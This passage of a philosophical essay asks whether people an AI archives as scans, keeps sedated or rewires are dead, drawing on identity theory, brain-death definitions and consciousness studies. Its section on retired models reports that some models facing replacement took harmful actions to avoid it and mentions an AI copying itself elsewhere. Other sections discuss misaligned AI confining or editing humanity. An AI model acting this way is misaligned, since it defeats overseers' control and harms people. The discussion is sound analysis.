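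Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34% leaned towards a psychological account of personal identity and 17% towards a biological one. The survey also asked about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Overall, 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% death. Supporters of psychological accounts favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while supporters of biological accounts favoured death by 70% to 12%. The 2020 edition asked about uploading, and about twice as many philosophers chose death as survival, so the assumption that an emulation would be the original person is a minority position.

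### Two Daves

The case against survival is clearest when the scan does no harm. In Chalmers's example, a man called Dave has his brain scanned and walks away (BioDave), while an emulation of him wakes up in a computer (DigiDave). Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's body could turn DigiDave into Dave.

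One reply is that a person survives as whoever continues him most closely. Dave survives as BioDave while BioDave is around, and as DigiDave if he isn't. This makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else, which many people find hard to accept. It would also cause trouble if an AI ran two emulations from the same stored scan. Neither would continue the woman more closely than the other, so starting the second might mean that she no longer survived as the first.

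Chalmers thinks optimists about uploading have a better reply, which comes from Derek Parfit and treats the scan as fission. Dave can't be strictly identical to two people who differ from each other, but he can have the relationship to both of them that makes survival worth wanting. On this view, a woman about to be scanned could look forward to the lives of any emulations that someone later ran from her file, whether there were one or ten.

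Optimists argue that if surgeons replaced 1% of Dave's brain with working silicon every month, he would presumably survive each replacement, up to the hundredth. The surgeons could do the same over hours, or seconds, and eventually all at once. Conscious Entities' *Mind uploading* (2015) describes a similar argument by Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who see no reason why slow replacement should preserve identity better than quick replacement.

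Chalmers thinks the pessimists' best answer is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose owners replace every plank over the years is arguably the same ship, whereas a duplicate they build from scratch is a new one. A stored scan has no intermediate stages, so the pessimists' answer applies fully to it. Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate to let anyone destroy his brain to upload it. Restarting a preserved brain troubles him less, and he compares it to waking from a long coma.

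Bensinger thinks this sort of hesitation is a mistake because he sees no physical difference that could make uploading feel different from walking through a doorway. He says one brain state can "become" another only if the earlier state influences the later one through a lawful physical connection and the later one keeps nearly all of the same memories, goals and personality. A faithful emulation meets both conditions. He thinks people who expect oblivion picture the mind as a ghost that might not make the journey, even if they would deny believing in ghosts.

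One of the commenters under *When is a mind me?* objects that rejecting a nonphysical soul doesn't prove that the right computation is enough to be a particular person. Someone could believe that minds are entirely physical and still think that the living brain matters. This is a good objection, because walking through a doorway differs physically in many ways from entering a machine that destroys your brain. Bensinger needs all of those differences to be irrelevant to whether your experience continues, and his opponents deny that they are. But his opponents still have to explain which difference matters, and why people survive the gradual replacement of the matter in their brains.

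Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading can work only if a mind is an abstract object. A person could then have many instances, as a book has many copies. He adds that this conflicts with the leading theories of personal identity, which treat a mind as a particular concrete thing. If minds are abstract objects, people in storage would still exist, just as a novel still exists when nobody is reading it. But this view may imply too much, since many philosophers think that abstract objects can't be destroyed, in which case cremation wouldn't end a person's existence either.

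### How Bensinger can accept emulation and still call storage killing

Bensinger holds that an emulation could be the same woman, and also that an AI kills her by storing the file from which she could be emulated. These claims may seem inconsistent, but his account of the self helps explain why he accepts both. He describes a mind as "a bunch of experience-moments implemented in brain-moments", linked by memory and cause. A stored file has no such moments. Running it would continue the series, but if nobody ever runs it, the series ends when she is scanned.

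Karnofsky, in *What counts as death?*, also follows Parfit in holding that each of us is constantly being replaced by a successor, and so he finds the puzzles about copies much less troubling. On a view like this, going to sleep and being scanned are harmless if a suitable successor wakes up, but storage is fatal if no successor ever does, no matter how good the file is.

That is a reasonable account of what the woman needs in the long run. It is less clear what it implies about her while nobody has run the scan but somebody still might.

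### Living things that stop and start

Supporters of brain preservation cite deep-cooling heart operations in which a patient's life seems to pause. Under the usual American legal definition, which Blog of the APA quotes, someone is dead after an irreversible end to circulation and breathing, or to all functions of the entire brain. The patient's circulation and breathing have stopped, but she is still legally alive because they can be restarted. More philosophical definitions also require irreversibility, such as the irreversible loss of personhood, an example in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*.

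Clinics also freeze human embryos, sometimes for many years, and some later grow into healthy children. The staff don't regard the frozen embryos as dead. But an embryo has never had thoughts or memories, so it is better evidence that a life can be paused than that a mind can be.

The most extreme examples are tardigrades, eight-legged animals usually less than half a millimetre long. They can survive for years almost completely dried out. Gilmore's *When do things die?* describes experiments from the early 1950s in which Paul Becquerel cooled dried tardigrades to within a twentieth of a degree of absolute zero, then revived them about two hours later. The biologist David Keilin argued that at such temperatures their metabolism stops rather than just slowing down.

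Philosophers disagree about whether a tardigrade in this state is alive. Steven Luper says it is. This makes sense if being alive depends on what an organism is able to do, since an organism can keep an ability without using it, just as a sleeping pianist still has the ability to play the piano. A few writers say the tardigrade is dead, and Fred Feldman says it is neither alive nor dead.

Gilmore defends Feldman's answer that the frozen tardigrade is neither alive nor dead. A living thing has to carry out at least some of the functions of life, and the tardigrade isn't moving, growing, repairing itself or taking anything in. But it doesn't seem dead either, because its organs and cells are largely undamaged and it needs only warmth and water to start again. A wallet is also neither alive nor dead, so the description isn't contradictory. It can even be true of something that used to be alive.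 When an amoeba divides in two, the original amoeba is gone, but Gilmore thinks it would be wrong to say that it died.

Feldman and Gilmore then have to say when a suspended animal dies. If someone drops a frozen tardigrade and it shatters, the natural answer is that it dies when it shatters, even though it stopped being alive earlier. So dying can't simply mean ceasing to be alive. It also can't mean permanently ceasing to be alive, because the tardigrade was never revived and so had already done that when it froze.

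Gilmore rejects the idea that a dormant organism dies when its revival becomes impossible. Gilmore's example is a dried tardigrade riding through space on a rock when all the surrounding stars explode. Radiation is now certain to destroy the animal before anything can revive it. But the radiation hasn't arrived yet and the animal's condition hasn't changed, so it would be strange to say that it has just died. Feldman amended his definition so that only obstacles to revival inside the organism count, but Gilmore rejects that version too.

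Like the exploding stars, an AI that controls everything and will never run its archive makes revival impossible from the outside, without altering anything on the drive. If the tardigrade isn't dead while the radiation is on its way, it is hard to see why the AI's decision should kill the people in the archive.

The comparison is imperfect because a tardigrade still has its body. On a biological account of identity, only organisms can be in suspended animation, and the woman's organism is dead. On a psychological account, the file could preserve her mind as the dried body preserves the animal. A good scan might be easier to restart than a chemically fixed brain, since it needs only a computer that can run it.

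### One scan with three possible futures

Suppose an AI scans a woman in year 0, destroys her body and stores the scan on a drive. In year 100, a random event determines whether the AI runs the scan, wipes it or keeps it forever without running it. The AI has no plan for the scan before then. So in year 50, the drive and everything around it are the same whichever outcome follows.

Two things can be physically identical even though only one of them is dead. Gilmore imagines that curators build a molecule-for-molecule copy of Lenin's body. The copy isn't dead, because it was never alive. Being dead, like being an ex-convict, depends partly on the past. But the three versions of the woman also have the same past, so their past doesn't distinguish them. Either she has the same status in year 50 in all three futures, or her status in that year depends on what happens later.

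| Her status in year 50 | The AI runs the scan in year 100 | The AI wipes it in year 100 | The AI keeps it forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive in every future | She wakes after a long pause | She dies in year 100 | She lives forever but never has another experience |
| Dead in every future | She comes back from the dead | She stays dead | She stays dead |
| Neither alive nor dead in every future | She starts living again | She dies in year 100, long after she stopped living | She never lives again and never dies |
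| Dependent on what happens later | She had never died | She had been dead since year 0 | She had been dead since year 0 |

Someone who says that she is alive in every future has to accept that a person can be alive without ever again doing or feeling anything. If the AI preserved the drive for ten billion years, she would be one of the longest-lived people in history, but she would have had no experiences since the scan.

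If she is **dead in every future**, then death is sometimes reversible. Hershenov accepts this for human organisms in *The Problematic Role of “Irreversibility” in the Definition of Death*, where he counts them as dead once their vital organs can't restart without outside help. Like Merkle, he wants a definition that doesn't depend on the equipment available, but he achieves this by dropping the requirement that death be irreversible. He imagines frozen people on their way to a clinic when the last technician who knows how to revive them dies. If death had to be irreversible, they would go from alive to dead without any change in their bodies.

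But Hershenov's own view implies that paramedics bring people back from the dead every day, and apparently that some surgical patients are dead for part of their operation. It also implies that a timer could determine whether the scanned woman counts as dead, which is hard to believe. If the AI connected the drive to a timer that would start the emulation automatically, she might no longer count as dead, since the system could restart itself. She would still count as dead if someone had to press a button.

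The claim that **in every future she is neither alive nor dead** avoids both problems, but it needs a third category and has some strange implications. If the AI wiped the drive, the woman would die a century after she stopped living. If robots scanned her some hours after her heart stopped permanently, she might go from being dead to being suspended. The category also gives forecasters very little guidance, because "an AI will leave everyone neither alive nor dead" could describe a future in which everyone soon wakes up or one in which nobody does.

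The remaining option is that her status depends on what happens later. Hershenov plausibly replies that later events can settle whether a battle was the start of a world war, but not whether the battle happened. Similarly, it seems fine to say that events in year 100 settle whether the woman's last experience was in year 0. It is much harder to believe that they settle whether she existed in year 50, because then the cause of her existence at that time would lie in the future. Some philosophers also think there are no facts yet about future events that could go either way. If they are right, there would be no fact in year 50 about whether she was alive.

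This option also means that nobody can be guilty of killing the woman by wiping the drive. If someone wipes it, nobody will ever run the scan, so she died in year 0. This holds even if he wipes the drive seconds before she would have woken up, although she would have been alive all along if he had run the scan instead.

Someone could avoid these problems by saying that the woman is dead if there is very little *chance* that anyone will run the scan. Bensinger's position seems close to this. In year 50 that chance is the same in all three futures, so whether she is dead then doesn't depend on what happens in year 100. But on this view people could still die without anything happening to them. If the AI planned to run everyone, cancelled the plan in year 51 and reinstated it in year 52, billions of people would die and come back to life without any change to their drives. A forecaster would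 also have to choose a probability below which people count as dead, and 1% seems no less arbitrary than 5%.

For someone who thinks the emulation would be the same woman, Feldman's third category has the most acceptable drawbacks. Under it, identical drives have the same status, wiping one can be a way of killing, and being stored is not an ordinary way of being alive. Someone who thinks the emulation would be a different person should say that the woman died in year 0, whatever the AI does with the file.

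### What someone in storage loses

It's possible to say how bad storage is for the woman without settling any of this. In an essay called *Death* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that death is bad for people because it deprives them of the good things that more life would have brought. Feldman later developed this idea, usually called the deprivation account, as a comparison between two lives:

loss = value of the life she would otherwise have had − value of the life she actually has

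If the woman would otherwise have had 50 more good years, and we measure value simply by counting such years, her loss in each future is as follows:

| What happens to her | Good years after the scan | Years lost |
|---|---|---|
| The AI runs her scan in year 100 and gives her 50 good years | 50 | 0 |
| The AI wipes the scan in year 100 | 0 | 50 |
| The AI keeps the scan forever without running it | 0 | 50 |
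| The AI burns her body in year 0 and makes no scan | 0 | 50 |

(Zero may understate her loss, since she might wake up to find that everyone she knew had gone.) Someone who is never run loses as much future life as someone who is cremated, even if the file keeps her in existence. Nagel thought it would be inappropriate to pity people who had been frozen for a while if they lost no conscious life as a result. He also thought that almost everyone would be indifferent to whether they died immediately or fell into a coma and died 20 years later without waking up.

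The size of her loss can depend on later events without any mystery, whereas it would be puzzling if her existence in year 50 did. Her loss depends on how her whole life goes, so nobody can calculate it until they know whether more of her life is to come. Someone in year 50 who gave her a 1% chance of 50 more good years would expect her to get half a year on average and lose the other 49.5. That person could fairly call her "effectively dead" without deciding whether she existed.

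This suggests that "effectively dead" is mainly a claim about loss, but not every large loss qualifies. The woman in Bostrom's model loses 97% of her life expectancy if a hostile AI confines her, but nobody would call her effectively dead while she was still conscious. The phrase fits the woman on the drive because she will probably lose all of her future experiences. A forecaster could say this more plainly by predicting that nobody in the archive will ever wake up.

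The deprivation account can't replace a theory of identity. If the emulation isn't the original woman, the 50 good years in the first row of the table belong to someone else, and her own loss is still 50 years. Parfit's followers might reply that she needn't mind, since the emulation has everything that makes survival worth wanting. But then they are crediting her with the emulation's years, and anyone who rejects their view of survival has no reason to accept that her loss is zero.

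Her existence could also matter to the Epicurean objection that death leaves nobody to be harmed. If she still exists as a suspended person, somebody on the drive is missing out on 50 years, so the objection doesn't apply to her. Defenders of the deprivation account think the cremated woman loses just as much, but they have to explain how the loss can be hers when she no longer exists.

Whether the woman is suspended or dead matters less than one might expect for deciding whether to protect the drive. Either way, wiping it deprives her of 50 years if someone was about to run the scan, and of nothing if nobody ever would have. Hershenov reaches a similar conclusion about organ donors. He thinks death can be reversible, so he argues that a transplant team can wrong a dead person by taking organs she would need to come back. Similarly, someone who considers the woman dead could still insist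 that nobody has the right to wipe the drive.

### How companies store retired AI models

AI companies already have to decide what to do with systems they no longer run, some of which might conceivably have experiences. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, as published on November 4, 2025, Anthropic commits to keeping the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of every model it has publicly released. It makes the same commitment for models it uses significantly inside the company from that date on. The commitment lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

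Anthropic wants to be able to make retired models available again, and gives several reasons for caring about their retirement. Users get attached to particular models, and researchers may want to study them. In some tests, models that faced replacement took harmful actions to avoid it. The most speculative reason is that retirement might matter to the models themselves.

Keeping a model's weights doesn't commit a company to running them. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in line with the number of models. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but made an exception and kept it available to paying users. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company isn't committing to do the same for every model. Most retired models could therefore end up much like the woman on the drive, with somebody looking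 after the file but no definite plan to run it.

The deprivation account implies that a retired model loses something only if running it would be good for it, and Anthropic says it is uncertain about its models' moral status. It is also unclear who would be in storage. Thousands of people can use the same model at once, and its weights don't contain their individual conversations, so the weights are more like Goldwater's book than a record of one person's life. Bostrom and Shulman propose preserving the states of early AI systems for their later benefit, which could save more of what was particular to each one. If anyone was there to benefit, people would have a reason to run them again.

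Critics disagree about whether Anthropic has promised too little or too much. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, notes that the models may not outlast the company and suggests arranging for others to preserve them if it closes. The essay *On model weight preservation* argues that if Anthropic had to shut down a truly dangerous model, keeping its weights might be reckless, because someone could steal them or the AI could copy itself elsewhere. One suggested compromise is to keep dangerous weights offline and isolated, the way laboratories store smallpox.

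## Whether a permanently sedated population is alive in the way that matters

A woman whom an AI keeps permanently sedated still has a living body and her original brain, so she is much harder to call dead than the woman on the drive. Feldman's third category, neither alive nor dead, doesn't fit someone who breathes, digests food and fights off infections.

An AI could produce a sedated population in several ways, and the arguments differ for each:

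- It could destroy the parts of people's brains that produce consciousness and keep their bodies alive.
- It could leave their brains intact and use a drug to keep them in a dreamless sleep, from which they would wake if the drug wore off.
- It could give them a drug that leaves them awake and content but unable to plan or decide anything.

Destroying part of the brain isn't sedation in the ordinary sense, but to a visitor the result might look exactly like a dreamless sleep.

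### Brain death

Before the 1950s, doctors rarely had to ask which organ's failure counted as death, because when the heart, lungs or brain failed, the others soon did too. Ventilators changed this by keeping blood circulating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. In 1968, a Harvard Medical School committee proposed counting these patients as dead, partly because their care was expensive and surgeons wanted organs for transplants.

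There are now three main definitions based on the brain:

- **Whole-brain:** a person is dead when her entire brain, including the brainstem, has irreversibly stopped functioning. American law accepts this as one of two ways to be dead.
- **Brainstem:** a person is dead when damage to her brain has irreversibly removed her capacity for consciousness and her ability to breathe unaided. British doctors use this definition.
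- **Higher-brain:** a person is dead when she irreversibly loses the capacity for consciousness, even if she still breathes unaided. Many philosophers support this, but no country has adopted it and nobody has a validated test for it.

The definitions differ on patients in a vegetative state, who breathe unaided, sleep and wake, but show no sign of awareness. Their brainstems work, so they are alive on the whole-brain and brainstem definitions. On the higher-brain definition, they are dead if they can never regain consciousness. If an AI destroyed everyone's higher brain, the population would therefore be legally alive everywhere but dead according to many philosophers.

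A person in a drugged sleep is alive by all three standards. A person has the capacity for consciousness if they have the neurological equipment for awareness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in a dreamless sleep or a reversible coma still have it.

Some bioethicists would let people choose which definition of death applies to them. New Jersey already lets residents opt out of being declared dead on the basis of brain death. This is partly why Jahi McMath has two dates of death, one in 2013 under California's brain-death rules and one in 2018 in New Jersey, after her circulation failed. Like Greenblatt's definition, this approach makes whether a person counts as dead depend partly on what she accepts. Critics object that an attacker could then be guilty of either murder or aggravated assault, depending on what the victim thought of brain death.

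### When the person ends

The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks the whole-brain definition combines two different kinds of death. The brain produces consciousness and helps coordinate the body, but largely in different places. In *Brain death, cortical death and persistent vegetative state*, he compares two patients. One is brain-dead, but with a ventilator and other support her body can sustain a pregnancy for months. The other has lost almost all of her brain's control over her body but is still conscious. Their bodies work about equally well, yet whole-brain theorists say only the conscious patient is alive. McMahan infers that the theorists must be relying on her consciousness, even though they deny that consciousness is necessary for life.

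He concludes that a person and her organism can die at different times. The organism dies when its parts irreversibly stop working together, and the person ceases to exist when her brain irreversibly loses the capacity for consciousness. To show that people aren't organisms, he imagines surgeons moving your brain into your identical twin's body. Most people think you would wake up in that body, even though your original organism was left behind. He also points to conjoined twins with two heads and one shared body. They are two people, so they can't both be the same organism.

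On McMahan's view, an AI that destroyed everyone's higher brain would have killed everyone, even if all eight billion bodies lived on. His critics object that this view implies that a person and an organism are present wherever we see one human being, and that only one of them can think. But someone who believes that we *are* organisms can still accept his argument that patients who have lost their higher brain no longer have any interest in staying alive, even if they remain alive. Both sides could then agree that the AI has taken everything that made people's lives worth having, while disagreeing about whether it has killed them.

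In *Identity, the badness of death, and a life-processes basis*, Minemura (2026) criticises McMahan for tying survival to the original brain and for separating the conscious subject's death from the organism's. He thinks this leaves it unclear what ultimately makes death bad, and he prefers a biological account. Because McMahan ties survival to the original brain, he would say that drugged sleepers still exist but that people stored as scans ceased to exist when their brains did. Merkle would say that both groups could still be recovered.

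### A switch that still works

The closest medical case to drugged sleep is a rare kind of vegetative state. The patient has damage to the reticular formation, a part of the lower brain that works rather like an on-off switch for consciousness. Her cortex, the outer layer of the brain where most conscious activity happens, is intact. She can't wake up in practice, but something that did the reticular formation's job could in principle revive her.

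McMahan says that this patient still exists. McMahan (1995) explains in *The Metaphysics of Brain Death* that a mind survives if enough of the tissue that produces it remains potentially functional, even if no one can currently make it work. But he thinks her life is no longer worth living, and that there is little reason to treat her differently from a patient who has ceased to exist.

That second judgement is much less plausible for a drugged sleeper. Doctors can't repair the patient's switch, so she loses very little if they treat her as dead. The sleeper's switch still works, and she could wake tomorrow if the AI stopped drugging her. Her life is worth nothing to her while she is unconscious, but she has a strong interest in waking up. This makes her a harder case than most vegetative patients. She hasn't gone, but simply calling her alive seems inadequate.

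In *The End of Life* (1986), James Rachels distinguishes being alive, which is biological, from having a life, which is biographical and includes a person's history, plans, work and relationships. He thought being alive matters mainly because it allows us to have a life. People whose higher brains the AI has destroyed are still biologically alive, but their biographies are over. A sleeper who wakes after 20 years has a long gap in her biography. If she never wakes, her biography ended on the day the AI drugged her, and on the deprivation account she loses as much as if the AI had killed her.

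### Sedation that nobody will lift

Doctors already declare some people dead when it might still be possible to revive them. In one form of organ donation, doctors withdraw life support after a decision to let the patient die, and her heart stops. The surgeons then wait, usually for five minutes, in case her circulation restarts by itself. Someone might still be able to restart it, but nobody will, because that would go against the decision to let her die. Supporters of this practice say that for a patient to be dead, the loss of circulation only has to be permanent, not irreversible. If permanence is enough, an AI that will never lift the sedation may seem to have already killed everyone it sedated.

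In *An Alternative to Brain Death*, McMahan rejects this reasoning because a later decision not to revive someone can't determine whether she was already dead. The case of the woman on the drive raised the same difficulty in year 50.

Even someone who accepts the practice needn't apply it to the sleepers. The donor's circulation won't restart unless somebody intervenes, whereas the sleepers would wake up if the AI stopped drugging them. Stored scans are more like the donor, because they stay inactive until someone runs them. If the AI broke down, the sleepers might start waking up within hours, although they would then have to find food and water, while the scans would stay unchanged until the hardware failed.

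The donor's brain also starts to deteriorate soon after her blood stops flowing, so doctors who declare her dead are at most slightly early. A sleeper's brain could stay in working order for decades, but not forever unless the AI also stopped ageing. If the AI sedated a 40-year-old woman who would otherwise have lived to 80, she would lose a year of her remaining waking life for every year she slept. A sedated population that had no children would die out in about a century, which Greenblatt would count as extinction.

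### Judging awareness from outside

Most of these arguments assume that we know whether a sedated person is conscious, but doctors have found this hard to judge. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) studied 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centres in several countries. Staff first examined each patient for signs of awareness, such as following a spoken instruction. They then gave instructions like "imagine playing tennis" or "imagine opening and closing your hand", and looked for a response using a brain scanner, scalp electrodes, or both.

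Brain tests detected a response to commands in 60 of the 241 patients (25%) who had shown none at the bedside. Of the 241, 101 had shown some other sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The bedside examination classed the other 140 as unconscious, and the brain tests detected a response in 28 of them (20%).

The cause of the injury seemed to matter a lot. The tests detected hidden responses in 39 of 108 (36%) unresponsive patients with traumatic brain injuries, but in only 4 of 45 (9%) whose brains had been short of oxygen, for instance after a cardiac arrest.

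These tests also miss many people. The brain tests detected a response in only 43 (38%) of another 112 patients who could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside. The tasks require someone to understand an instruction, remember it and concentrate for minutes at a time, so a patient could be aware and still fail. Among the unresponsive patients, the tests found hidden responses in 46% of those tested with both the scanner and electrodes, compared with 18% of those tested with only the scanner and 13% of those tested with only electrodes. Some of that gap could be due to differences between the patients who got both tests and those who got only one.

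The study doesn't show that a quarter of all unresponsive patients are aware. Its sample wasn't representative, many of the patients had survived for months after their injuries, and the share with hidden responses ranged from 2% to 45% across the centres. The study is even less useful for estimating how many sedated people would be aware, because sedatives and injuries affect the brain differently.

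It does show that someone can lie still, ignore every instruction and be conscious. An AI that was paid to keep humans alive, or that cared only about their bodies, might have no reason to check for this, even though it could presumably measure brain activity far better than today's hospitals can. If its drug paralysed people without fully removing their awareness, they might spend decades awake and unable to move, and an observer who called them "effectively dead" because they looked peaceful would be badly mistaken.

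### More dead than dead?

In 2011, the psychologists Kurt Gray, Anne Knickman and Daniel Wegner reported that people attribute less of a mind to a vegetative patient than to a dead man. Participants read about David, who is in a car crash and, depending on the version, recovers, dies or enters a vegetative state. They then rated their agreement with six statements, such as "David knows right from wrong" and "David can remember the events of his life", from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The average rating was −0.29 for the dead David and −1.73 for the vegetative one.

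In a second experiment, some participants read about David's corpse instead. Non-religious participants no longer rated the vegetative David lower than the dead one. In a third, participants imagined having the accident themselves and rated the vegetative state as much worse than death.

Gomes, Parrott and Shepherd, in *More Dead than Dead?*, thought the wording explained the main result. In the original story, the accident destroyed David's entire brain except for the part that kept him breathing, which more or less gave readers the answer. The story also didn't make clear when the statements were supposed to be true. If someone asks whether Anna Karenina loves her son, nobody says no on the grounds that she is dead by the end of the novel. Similarly, people might agree that the dead David knows right from wrong because they are thinking of him when he was alive.

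They ran two online studies, with 186 and 193 participants. The first used the original statements, and the second added a phrase such as "after his accident" or "after his death" to each one. Both included a new version of the vegetative story that didn't mention the destruction of David's brain.

| Version of the story | Gray's first experiment | Gomes, original statements | Gomes, with the time specified |
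|---|---|---|---|
| David recovers | 1.77 | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| David dies | −0.29 | 0.43 | −1.70 |
| Vegetative, most of his brain destroyed | −1.73 | −1.50 | −2.12 |
| Vegetative, no mention of brain destruction | Not tested | −0.23 | −1.68 |

With the original statements, Gomes and colleagues got the same pattern as Gray's team. Once they specified the time, the ratings for the dead David fell by more than two points, and he scored almost the same as the vegetative David in the new story. The most religious third of participants still rated the dead David higher than the one with the destroyed brain, as you would expect from people who believe his soul lives on. Among everyone else, the differences between the dead and vegetative versions weren't statistically significant.

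Most people seem to think a permanently vegetative patient has about as much mind as a dead person, not less. Gomes and colleagues didn't retest the finding that people consider the vegetative state worse than death. That finding could still be correct, since people might fear, for example, being a burden to their families or being trapped and aware.

These results suggest that many people would see little difference between death and an AI destroying everyone's higher brain. They are much weaker evidence about drugged sleep, because both stories about a vegetative state said that David would never wake up, and neither described a healthy brain that someone was keeping asleep.

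### Awake, happy and unable to do anything

People on a drug that keeps them awake and content are conscious, so they are alive on every definition discussed here. The dispute is about whether such a life is worth much. Robert Nozick imagined a similar case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You might believe you were writing a great novel while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and he thought this showed that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. He thought we also want to actually do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with reality.

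The drugged population would be worse off than Nozick's volunteers in each of these ways. The volunteers chose to enter the machine, and inside it they feel that they are making decisions. The drugged people don't even have the illusion of writing a novel. Anyone who would refuse the machine for Nozick's reasons should therefore refuse the drug too, but someone who would accept the machine could still find the drug appalling.

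Hedonists, who think only pleasure and pain affect how well someone's life goes, reply that our reluctance to plug into Nozick's experience machine is poor evidence about what is good for us. We might worry that the machine will break down, or feel guilty about leaving our families, even though Nozick tells us to ignore such problems. We might also prefer our current life just because it is the one we have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias.

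Felipe De Brigard tested this last explanation in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010) by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in an experience machine by mistake, and could either stay or return to their real lives. When told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, nearly nine in ten chose to stay. Students split roughly evenly both when told nothing about their real life and when told that they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

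If people cared about reality above everything else, far more of them should have left, especially for Monaco. Yet many did give up the only life they remembered for one they knew nothing about, which is odd if they cared only about pleasure and familiarity. Bias may not be the only reason the others stayed, since they may have been attached to the friends they believed they had made in the machine, or doubted that they would cope as somebody else.

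In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers tried to remove the influence of status quo bias and self-interest on people's answers. When he asked people about a version close to Nozick's, more than four in five refused to plug in. He then asked other participants to choose for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with most of his enjoyable experiences in the machine. A small majority thought the machine would be better for him.

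These experiments make it hard to treat people's usual refusal to enter the machine as proof that a pleasant illusion is bad for them. They don't prove that hedonism is right, since a large minority still chose reality for the stranger. They are also only indirect evidence about a drugged population, because the machine offers a rich and varied life, and the participants were comparing two lives with clear heads. A consistent hedonist would have to say that an AI could improve most people's lives by drugging them into permanent bliss. She could still condemn the AI for acting without their consent, but she would have trouble identifying anything they had lost.

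### When sedation amounts to death

A forecaster can fairly count the destruction of everyone's higher brain as death, provided they mention that the bodies live on. People who disagree will mostly do so because they think we are organisms, and they have little reason to be more optimistic about the outcome. Better technology might not help much. An AI could perhaps grow new cortexes in the surviving bodies, but without a record of the old ones it would be creating new people. If it had kept scans and rebuilt each brain exactly, Merkle's followers would say that everyone had recovered, while McMahan would probably say that the bodies now belonged to eight billion duplicates.

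Drugged sleep isn't death, even if the AI intends to continue it forever. The people are still there, and a rescuer who disabled the AI could wake them. Predicting that "an AI will kill everyone" would therefore be misleading, and, as with the archive, it would be clearer to predict that nobody will wake up. If the AI keeps them asleep until they die of old age, it has taken the rest of their lives, but it did not kill them on the day it sedated them.

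People kept happy by a drug have lives of little worth, unless hedonism is true. They are alive whether or not the drug's effects are reversible, since even someone it had permanently changed would still be conscious. Reversibility matters because someone who comes off the drug can resume her own plans and say whether she would rather have stayed on it. If the AI has rewired her brain so that she will never want anything except the drug, stopping the doses won't bring her old plans back.

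## Whether altered people are survivors or replacements

A woman whose desires an AI has rewritten is awake, remembers her life and can make plans, so the arguments about storage and sedation don't show that she is dead. If she has died, it is because the person who now has her memories is someone else. It is similarly unclear whether humanity as a whole has survived or been replaced if an AI changes everyone alive, or only changes what their descendants grow up to want.

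### Why an AI that cared about humans might edit them

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with a weak wish to preserve humans would probably preserve edited ones. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they suppose for the sake of argument that an AI picks up millions of preferences, including one for "free people getting what they want", and devotes a billionth of the universe to satisfying it. They doubt this would save us, because the wish would mix with whatever else the AI wanted, much as conservationists' love of nature mixes with their dislike of parasites.

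*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, another page of the supplement, points out that some horses survived technological progress because people happened to love them. People who love horses also castrate many of the males and choose which animals breed.

The wish itself could also mean many things. An AI might grant anyone's wishes until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or it might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might decide that all animals count almost equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Yudkowsky and Soares list these examples alongside the AI that steers human growth towards its own odd preferences and the one that leaves digitised brains alone in a simulation. They don't predict any of these outcomes. They mainly expect that an AI won't care about humans even slightly,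 and that if it did, the result would be stranger than their examples.

Paul Christiano argued the other side in an exchange with Soares. He distinguishes kindness towards creatures that already exist from a taste for creatures of a certain sort. Someone who only liked the look of cows might replace them with better-looking cow-shaped objects. But people also care a little about what actual cows want, and try not to do things to them that the cows would find crazy if they understood. Christiano thinks humans as a whole would spend well over a millionth of their resources on the wishes of whatever weak creatures happen to exist. Humans are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, so he finds it striking that anyone could be confident an AI would be a million times less kind than humans.

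He also thinks this sort of kindness tends to correct itself. If you try to help some creatures and they tell you they hate it, you try something else. An AI with a trace of the same attitude would notice that people didn't want to be rewired, and would stop.

Soares replied that he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 helping them grow into wiser beings who understood friendship. He also doubted that people would object in time. Their preferences aren't very consistent, so they might accept every small step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

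Christiano's argument is a good reason not to be sure that an AI would have no kindness at all, but a weaker reason to expect the right kind, because people who care a little about cows have also bred them for milk and meat for thousands of years. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep humans and warp them rather than kill them, and thought the argument might support a chance of at least 1 in 1,000.

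### Parfit on partial survival

Derek Parfit thought that what matters in survival comes in degrees, whereas people usually assume that the woman either survives the AI's changes or doesn't. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes direct psychological connections between a person at one time and at another, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention, or still having the same belief or desire. A person at one time is strongly *connected* to a person at another if they share at least half as many of these links as hold from one day to the next in nearly everyone's life. They are *continuous* if a chain of strong connections joins them, even if few direct links remain. For example, a man of 80 may remember nothing about being five and want none of the same things, so he is barely connected to the boy he was, but he is still continuous with him.

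Parfit thought that both relations matter, but that connectedness matters more. His example is a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. The nobleman fears he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her never to revoke it, even if he begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of him as gone and of the man asking her as somebody else.

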